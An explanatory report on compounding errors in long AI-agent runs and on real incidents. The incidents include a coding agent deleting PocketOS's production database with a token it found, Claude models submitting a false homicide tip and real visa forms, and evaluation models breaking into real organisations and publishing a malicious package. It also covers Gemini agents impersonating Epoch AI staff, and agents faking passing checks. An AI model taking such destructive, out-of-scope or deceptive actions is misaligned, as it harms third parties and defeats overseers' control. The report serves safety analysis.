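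The quadratic bound describes the worst case, so it can't predict how a particular agent will do. Language models first learn by imitating human text, so the bound applies to them by analogy, but developers then train many agents further by rewarding success. For these agents too, the ability to get back on course can matter more over many steps than a small reduction in the error rate.

### Hard tasks can produce the same pattern

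Wrong steps can cluster even if no error ever causes another. Suppose an agent works on ten tasks of equal length. It gets each step wrong 1% of the time in nine of them and 50% of the time in the tenth, which is beyond its ability. Within each task, the errors are independent. When all the steps are pooled, a step is still wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 43% of the time after a wrong one, because an agent that has just made an error is probably working on the tenth task. These figures are very close to the ones Rahman and colleagues measured in software engineering.

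Their own counts are slight evidence of such a mixture. At average run lengths, the chain predicts at least one mistake in 57% of coding runs and 83% of terminal runs, but the annotators marked one in only about 45% of all runs. The comparison is rough, and differences in run length account for part of the gap. Still, such a gap would be expected if the mistakes were concentrated in a minority of difficult runs more heavily than the chain implies.

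If early errors cause later ones, catching the first prevents many others. But if the agent keeps making errors because the task is too hard for it, correcting one step does little for the next, and a person would do better to take the task away from it.

METR's curves raise the same difficulty at the level of whole tasks. If every task has its own constant risk per minute, the long tasks that an agent still completes will mostly be low-risk ones, so the average curve flattens as though the risk fell over time. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of METR's type can arise even when the risk rises within each task. A constant risk and a falling risk fit most of the curves equally well, so the flattening that persuaded Ord can't show that agents become safer as they work through a task.

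Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases, all of an agent's attempts at a METR task ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Much of an agent's success therefore depends on which task it gets. Zhao then used the repeated runs to estimate whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. The runs didn't show a falling risk for any model, and they suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued, which these data can't confirm. It is still unclear whether the risk rises or falls within a task.

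### Experiments that plant an error

To find out whether one error causes the next, researchers have to insert an error themselves and leave the task unchanged. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

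All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every turn right. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The risk of an error accumulated faster than it would at a fixed rate because the models became less accurate on individual turns as the conversation grew.

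Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations, the length of the text and the errors in it. They rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had some effect, while the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. But the models did worse as the researchers put more errors into the history, and being larger did not prevent this. Task difficulty can't explain the difference, because the tasks were the same.

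Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The other models became more accurate when they could see only the last few turns, which limited their exposure to earlier answers. Instructing models to recheck earlier totals had mixed results. It helped some models at first but filled up their context sooner, and some reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

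This escape is less useful to an agent that depends on its own history. The storage agent can't ignore the list it wrote ten steps earlier, because it acts on that list. Reasoning models in Kraishan's experiment also detected planted tool faults less often than ordinary models. The two results are compatible if reasoning keeps a model from imitating its past errors but not from relying on false information that it needs.

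In another experiment, reported in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) manipulated the first decision. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by moving through networks of linked facts, each of which contained a path to the answer. They compared an agent that always took the best-looking next link, one that kept several promising paths open (beam search), and one that simulated a little way ahead before choosing (lookahead).

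Some networks contained traps, which were links that scored well at once but led to a bad region. The agents without lookahead often chose a trap at the first step, and they rarely recovered from an early error. All three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all three failed when the researchers forced the trap. The first move therefore caused the difference in results, although traps lead to a bad region by definition, which partly explains the failures that followed them.

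Lookahead delayed the first error and made recovery more common at every stage. It worked because the agent knew exactly where each link led and could simulate a move without making it. An agent on a live system usually has no such simulator, so it can't check the effects of a deletion before making it.

Both experiments show that an early error can cause later ones, so the clustering in real runs is probably not all due to hard tasks. They don't show how much of the clustering early errors cause. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from more realistic benchmarks and estimated that agents kept repeating an earlier mistake in about 20% of the failures on research questions, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. They made these estimates by reading annotated runs, without changing anything in them.

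### Stretching a task

If errors came at a constant rate, an agent's success rate would fall most steeply as the first steps were added to a short task, and more gently afterwards. Wang, Bai and colleagues found a different pattern using HORIZON, a benchmark made up of families of tasks that grow longer by design. They measured a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't count towards it. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, or by joining several independent tasks together.

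The study covered more than 3,100 runs of versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. Success on robot tasks fell steeply with even small extensions.

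This pattern is evidence against a constant error rate, but it doesn't prove that errors spread. Extending a task may make it harder as well as longer, and the number of actions each extension adds varies between domains.

A long run can also cause errors that no earlier error explains. In one operating-system case, an agent was instructed not to modify sensitive system files, but much later it ran a script that deleted one, even though the instruction was still in its context. Wang, Bai and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and report that such failures, along with planning errors, come to dominate as tasks get longer. An AI judge assigned the causes, and the researchers checked its labels against a person's on only 40 runs, where agreement was good (kappa 0.84). Such forgetting would help explain why 39% of the mistakes in the last third of a run are still new ones, not results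 of earlier mistakes.

### Does compounding doom long runs?

Under the formula for independent errors, the chance of a run with no errors approaches zero as the run gets longer, however small the error rate. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, used an argument of this kind in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which Sinha and colleagues cite. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, so every piece is another chance to make an error.

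The argument assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never corrects itself. Self-conditioning breaks the first assumption by raising the error rate as the run goes on. If the model can correct its errors, the chance that the state is intact no longer falls toward zero as the run gets longer. With an error rate of 1% and a 10% chance of repair at each step, the state is intact about 91% of the time, however long the run lasts. Without repair, a 1,000-step run would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of staying intact.

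Agents repair some errors, but the terminal agents that Rahman and colleagues studied recovered far less often than the coding agents, so we cannot assume a high repair rate.

A lower error rate also postpones the decline, and agents have improved quickly. The best model in METR's study of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on a revised set of tasks. Small gains per step are enough to produce such growth. In the addition task, GPT-5 could process 2,176 words in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, its error rate would be about 0.01% per addition, the rate required for a 99% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Additions are much easier than decisions about somebody's data.

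Longer horizons are strong evidence against the prediction that compounding errors would keep agents to short tasks. A lower error rate alone would lengthen horizons, so the increase isn't evidence that agents have become better at recovering from errors. These horizons are also the task lengths at which agents succeed half the time. In Ord's constant-risk model, an agent's horizon for 99% success reaches a given length about six doublings after its horizon for 50% success does.

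The argument from recovery is also limited because some errors can't be repaired. For those steps *r* is zero, and the first formula applies across all the runs an agent ever makes. Suppose the storage agent deletes five volumes a night, and each has a 0.1% chance of being one that somebody needs. If these errors are independent and there are no copies, the chance that the agent deletes no needed volume in a year is 16%.

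## When a wrong step cannot be undone

The storage agent's poor odds over a year depend on the assumption that nobody can restore a deleted volume. If the cloud provider kept every deleted volume for six months, the same error rate would cause some annoyance but few losses. An action is irreversible if neither restoring the agent's own earlier state nor any later action can remove its effect. Whether a deletion is irreversible depends mostly on the safeguards people have set up, such as copies, waiting periods and limits on permissions. It can also be hard to tell at the time whether the data is gone for good. In April 2026, a small company had good reason to think that an agent had permanently destroyed three months of its customers' data, but it got the data back two days later.

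### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X the next day. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its version in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

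The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system used for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that a program uses as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

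The agent then used Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, to send one command deleting the volume that held the production data. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation. The backups disappeared from view too. Crane says it took nine seconds.

| Link in the chain | Who reports it | What would have broken it |
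|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a fix for a credential problem | Crane; Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had asked for a deletion | Asking a person first |
| It found a token on the user's machine | Both | Keeping the token where the agent could not read it |
| The token's powers went far beyond its purpose | Both | A token limited to domains |
| The API deleted the volume immediately | Both | A confirmation or a waiting period |
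| The backups vanished with the volume | Both, but they disagree about what happened to them | A recent copy with another company |

Railway's records showed the command and the token, but not the agent's task or reasoning. Crane is therefore the main source for how the chain began, and for the claim that the project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands. He also published the agent's answer when he asked it to explain itself, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. *Empty Pockets*, a column on The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, argues that this answer is not a confession, because a language model asked for an explanation produces plausible text from whatever is in its context, including the rules it broke. A guess would fit the known facts, but the agent's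 answer isn't independent evidence that it made one.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored its data from the newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

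On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. Crane had concluded from Railway's documentation that the backups were stored on the same volume as the data and had been deleted with it. According to Abdelwahab, the command made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who set up none of their own. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from.

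The deletion turned out to be reversible, but only by Railway, and PocketOS had no way of knowing that on Saturday. The recovery restored the records but could not undo the disruption to the rental firms that weekend.

### Where the blame lies

Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the way Railway handles backups. He says PocketOS had paid for the strongest model on offer and given it explicit safety rules. He concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice and that the systems receiving an agent's commands have to enforce the limits. He wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would do little to stop an agent that has already identified the volume to delete. Approval by text message or email would be a bigger obstacle.

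The Daily WTF puts more of the blame on PocketOS, which left a powerful key where an agent could find it, relied on one company for both its data and its recent backups, and gave too little supervision to a tool with a known record of accidents. It doubts that an API should require confirmation at all, since most cloud providers assume that a request with valid credentials is intentional. It also counts PocketOS among the users who turn off Cursor's approval prompts, though Crane never says he did.

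They also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation or environment, while Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, plus a separate system of permissions for third-party apps. He thinks the right scope existed, but that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear and led the customer to a token that was too powerful. A writer at The Daily WTF went through the steps of creating a project token and found that even this narrowest kind can do anything within one environment. If PocketOS needed to change domains in production, the narrowest ordinary token would still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. Crane was wrong that every token had full powers, but Railway does not seem to have offered a token limited to domains.

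The agent made the first mistake when it chose to delete a volume without checking what was on it. But the missing delay in Railway's API looks like the most serious failure, because a delay protects the data even if a customer forgets a token in a file or a better model guesses wrong. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, and Railway gave its API the same delay after the incident. PocketOS still needed a recent copy elsewhere, because it lost access to both its data and its backups through one command to one company. That shared cause also makes estimates of how likely such a loss is unreliable.

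A delay of this kind has a limit that is easy to write down. If it takes a time *D* for somebody to notice the deletion and a further time *R* to cancel it, a waiting period of length *W* saves the data only if

*D* + *R* < *W*

Crane noticed and wrote to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been long enough. The finance team in the storage example would not miss its volume until the end of the quarter, weeks after that window would have closed.

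### Destructive actions in runs that passed

PocketOS found out about its loss because its product stopped working. Rahman and colleagues searched for destructive actions in all 2,518 of their benchmark runs, including those that had passed. They used a keyword search to find candidates. An AI judge then read the whole run containing each candidate and recorded whether the task had required the action, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

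The audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the tasks required. In 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk, and 75% of the actions, or about 49, were irreversible. Most were severe operations on files, data or databases. The 65 actions affected at most 2.6% of runs. But if irreversible actions occurred at the same rate in a company whose agents did a thousand comparable tasks a day, it would see about 20 of these unnecessary actions daily.

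An agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark tested the finished project, so the run counted as solved. Another agent deleted the packages installed in its environment. A third killed the process recording its session, and its run also passed. Rahman and colleagues observe that many of these actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going.

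The audit's numbers are less certain than they look. The two AI judges disagreed more about unsafe actions than about anything else they classified. Rahman and colleagues say they therefore report how common these actions are as a range, yet they give the total, 65, as a single figure. They also found that a simple keyword scan misses 77% of the unsafe actions. The audit itself began with a keyword search, which is hard to reconcile with that finding unless the scan they tested was narrower. If the first search also missed actions, the true number is higher. These were benchmark runs, so the destroyed files were probably test material.

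The 77% is still a warning for anyone who plans to catch destructive commands by their wording. A filter can look for the usual delete command, but it would miss a script that overwrites a file with an empty one. The command that cleared the disk might be harmless in another directory, and its text would not show which directory held the only copy of the data.

While reading the runs, Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success. They wrote placeholder solutions, simulated finished runs, or forged passing checks, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test to expose them. A fake result destroys nothing at first, but it does lasting harm once somebody publishes it or builds on it, because correcting the original file doesn't correct the work that used it.

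### Why restoring the agent is not enough

When a program goes wrong, the usual remedy is to restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. This is called a rollback. For an agent, the checkpoint contains the context, its notes and perhaps the files in its workspace.

To see what a rollback leaves out, let *m* stand for everything the checkpoint covers and *w* for the rest of the world. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at step 30, the agent sends an email at step 35, and something goes wrong at step 40. The rollback changes the overall state from

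(*m*₄₀, *w*₄₀) to (*m*₃₀, *w*₄₀)

The email is still in somebody's inbox, but the agent no longer has any record of sending it. Its process model now describes the world as it was at step 30, so the rollback removed one error but may have introduced another. A harness can reduce the problem by including more in *m*, for example by saving the agent's whole virtual machine, but it can't include another company's database or a colleague's memory of what they read.

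Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed multi-agent runs and checked how often a rollback would have been enough. In 35, restoring the agent's state to just before the first fault would have sufficed. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An AI model made these judgments, so the exact split is uncertain, but the larger group shows that a rollback can fail even when nothing outside the system has changed. In the run with the renamed chat account, the change was outside the system, so restoring the agent would not have restored the account's old name.

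If an effect falls outside the checkpoint, the remaining option is to compensate for it with a new action, such as refunding a wrong payment or sending a second email to correct the first. Compensation adds to the record without erasing anything, so some of the effect usually remains. The bank may keep its fee, and the recipient may have acted on the first email before the second arrived. Compensation also requires somebody to know what the agent did, and Wang and colleagues point out that agent frameworks often keep no record of which effects have already occurred.

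### How a restored agent can pay twice

A rollback can also cause new damage by making an agent repeat what it has already done. Repetition is harmless if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. In symbols, an operation *f* on a state *x* is idempotent if

*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. Deleting a storage volume by its identification number is idempotent because nothing is left to delete the second time, whereas "delete the oldest volume" removes another volume each time. An idempotent action can still be irreversible, as deleting a volume by its number is if there are no copies.

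Repeating a payment request normally moves the money again, so many payment services let the sender attach an idempotence key, a unique label for the intended payment. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and moves no money. An ordinary program can therefore recover safely from a lost connection by resending the saved request with its original key.

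An agent can defeat this protection even when the payment service works correctly. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to pay a cleaning company 1,200 euros for invoice 4471.

1. The model writes a payment request with the note "March cleaning". The harness computes a key from the text of the request and sends both.
2. The service pays, but the harness crashes before it saves the reply.
3. The harness restarts from a checkpoint made before the payment, so nothing in the agent's context shows that it has paid.
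4. The agent finds an unpaid invoice and again decides to pay it. The model writes the request from scratch, this time with the note "Cleaning, March".
5. The harness computes a different key from the different text. The service has never seen this key and pays a second time.

According to Wang and colleagues, one way agents change an old problem of computer engineering is that an agent's retry may differ in form or content from the original request, so a key derived from the original may not match. They cite work showing that agents restored by current checkpoint-and-rollback frameworks can repeat payments that had already gone through. The second payment would not count as a mistake by the agent, since it acted correctly on the evidence it had.

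The harness can avoid the double payment here by building the key from something the model doesn't rephrase, such as the invoice number, and saving it before sending the request. After a rollback, it can also query the service to find out what has already happened before letting the agent continue. Neither measure prevents every duplicate. An agent that splits the invoice into two payments on its second attempt may produce new keys, and some services, such as ordinary web forms, don't accept keys and usually process whatever is submitted.

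### Forms sent to real institutions

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on runs in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The company had started reviewing its records in July, initially to look for incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the company described four types of behaviour, including submitting forms the model should not have submitted. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far "had minimal real-world impact".

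In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Late in the evening of 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip claiming that the writer had seen someone matching the description near the scene, and left the name and contact fields empty.

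According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The false tip therefore broke no explicit rule, unless misleading a murder investigation counts as destructive. Anthropic says the model appeared to be producing example content for the task and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but the website had no way to distinguish example content from a real witness's tip, so the police were sent a false tip regardless of the model's purpose.

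A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the department nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those weeks on an invented witness, and no later correction would have recovered the time. The outcome was harmless, but Anthropic did not control it, since the only safeguard that worked belonged to the recipient.

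The evidence about federal forms is thinner. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the partisan American outlet PJ Media, cites a State Department official who confirmed that an Anthropic model submitted 19 applications for temporary visas in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. The department processed none of them. *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language report from The Insider, adds that all 20 were incomplete. Anthropic's report describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, could not use the practice version, and submitted the form on the real website. The company did not name the agency, so this may or may not be one of the visa applications.

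Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated testing process behind the tip and added a validation step for future tests. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the company's report on broader changes. Anthropic dropped some evaluations, moved others offline or rebuilt them so they no longer reach live websites, restricted the models' internet tools, and built software to detect and block such behaviour. Moving evaluations offline is the most dependable of these measures, because restoring a checkpoint can undo a form submission to a simulated website.

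Anthropic can do little about forms already sent except tell the recipient, because only the recipient can remove a false entry from its files. On the day of the disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but PJ Media notes that it named no penalty for noncompliance. Based on PJ Media's dates, the State Department learned of the first 19 applications about 14 months after receiving them.

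## How agents leave their task when something blocks them

The model that submitted a real government form did so after it could not use the practice version, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to get past a credential problem. Each got around what was blocking its task in a way nobody had authorised.

The storage agent could do the same. Suppose the finance team has locked its volume, so the delete command fails. The volume counts as unused under the agent's 60-day rule, so the agent looks for a way to remove the lock. Its own account doesn't have permission to do that, but the agent finds a maintenance script that runs under an administrator's account. It uses the script to unlock the volume, then deletes the volume.

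Unlocking a locked volume is a reasonable step towards deleting it, and running the script is a reasonable way to unlock it. But the company authorised the agent to delete unused volumes, not to overrule the finance team. The agent now judges each action by whether it removes the latest obstacle and no longer by whether it belongs to the task. The error message may not help, because it would be the same whether somebody left the lock on by accident or set it to prevent this deletion.

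### Four tests that reached real organisations

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a piece of secret text called the flag. Anthropic runs them without the filters that block hacking in its released products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that models in three of these exercises had broken into the systems of real organisations.

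The testing company Irregular had built the exercises. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic counts seven runs across the four incidents, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

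| Model | What blocked it | What it assumed | What it affected | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had made its own target unreachable | Outside machines belonged to the exercise | An unrelated organisation's system and one person's data | Its token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | A real company with a similar name was taking part | The company's user records | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
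| Claude Mythos 5 | It lacked an account for publishing software | The internet was simulated | 15 outside systems and a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | The internet was a sealed replica | One unrelated company's system | The model stopped |

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the exercise had become impossible and issued a command that should have ended the run, but a configuration error in the harness kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile it looked for permitted ways to reach the target, then explored further and entered a system unrelated to the exercise.

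Mythos 5 went through the longest chain of workarounds. Within about 70 actions, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to reach the fictional company. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. The model tried and failed to get the money, then found another way to register. It published the package more than 1,300 actions after deciding to do so.

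Trying to get money is a reasonable response to a phone service that charges for numbers but, as Anthropic points out, an unlikely part of a capture-the-flag exercise. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies checking new software, which limited the damage.

### A false premise supplied by people

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the false statement about internet access. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, which is a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers intend. If a model has good reason to believe that everything it can reach is part of an exercise, it is doing its assigned task when it attacks what it finds.

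By September, Anthropic no longer thought it was enough to rely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, as its first account had. For the second account, researchers changed what the models had seen, reran them from chosen points in the records, and checked whether they acted differently. They did this for three of the incidents and examined the one with the early Opus 4.6 in less depth.

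People had given Mythos 5 the false belief that the internet it was using was simulated, but the model itself explained away evidence against this. At action 81 it wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly expressed that judgment at only 1% of its actions during the run.

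The researchers then strengthened the evidence just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. In 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, the model now said that its target might be real, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45%, as it had before. One line explicitly stating that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

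Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that the company was real only reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against it from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read information without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. An accurate statement about the internet connection might therefore have had little effect on this model without a statement about permission.

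The internal research model was the only one that stopped after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions depend on one another, it might continue much longer, but Anthropic does not know whether they do.

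Google gave a similar explanation for a test in May, also run by Irregular, in which a Gemini model entered the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Google called it a case of mistaken identity and said the model had acted appropriately because it stopped each time. Three stops are better evidence than one of how a model usually behaves. But the reruns of Anthropic's model show how little a single stop reveals about this, and Google's statement doesn't settle the question for Gemini.

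The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem, though no false statement about internet access was involved. The institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to the AI Incident Database, many of Mythos 5's actions were reportedly attempts to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code, and the institute contained the activity and identified no resulting harm.

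These runs suggest that models can leave their task without being told that they are offline, but the models may still have had other false beliefs. Techopedia reports that Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub was real and that its actions there could have real consequences, but the institute cautions that what the model understood is unclear. The institute also hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, and an error in its prompt may have made some tasks impossible.

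### Impossible tasks and orders to continue

In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it lost its target or failed to find the flag on it. To test whether permission to quit would have helped, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When researchers reran the model from the point where its target disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time. When they reran it from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. Permission to quit therefore seems to work best before the agent has started on a workaround.

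Instructions about scope also lost their effect as Mythos 5 kept acting. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were permitted and varied how many turns the model took after reading it.

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in Mythos 5's context after three turns. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent actions outweigh the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The pattern resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their addition task, except that Mythos 5 was continuing a plan rather than repeating wrong sums.

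In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested agents' persistence by asking them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the model's built-in safeguards switched on. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, has not independently confirmed which model the agents used.

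On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test records, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives the number of agents in the experiment as 80. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch AI received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had placed on the site. Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning.

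The two organisations then moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognised that they were using a copy and returned to the real site. Trajectory Labs blocked their route, but the agents found others. Epoch AI later agreed to more experiments with internet access, and the agents again reached its live systems. Trajectory Labs suspended all the tests on 2 November, as Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports.

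The order never to give up is a more plausible cause of the agents' return to the real site than a belief that everything was simulated, since they had distinguished the real site from the copy. Confirming this would require giving agents the same impossible task without that order and counting how many still left the task. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs says it never asked for break-ins or impersonation but admits it should have obtained Epoch AI's consent first.

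Companies can give agents impossible tasks by accident. In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the problems had no solution of the intended kind, according to Ajeya Cotra on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The storage agent would also have an impossible task if it were told to free a certain amount of space and the company had no unused volumes left.

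### Differences between models

Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation to test whether the premise and the instructions fully explained the models' behavior. If they did, different models would behave much the same in the same situation. In one set of 150 runs, models could solve a capture-the-flag exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another set, models worked on coding, data and system administration tasks that they could finish only by crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in.

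| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first column. Anthropic also calls it the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but by the company's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. The two columns rank the models differently, which suggests that they don't measure a single tendency. Opus 5 is an extreme example of this. It declined to proceed every time researchers had it take over from Mythos 5 just before the harmful plan, but it almost always went ahead when it took over from the internal research model at a similar point.

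The rates are a poor estimate of how often models would do such things in ordinary use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks were impossible by design. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also said, correctly in this case, that the systems or people it dealt with were fake. The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, although Anthropic has reservations about the exact ranking.

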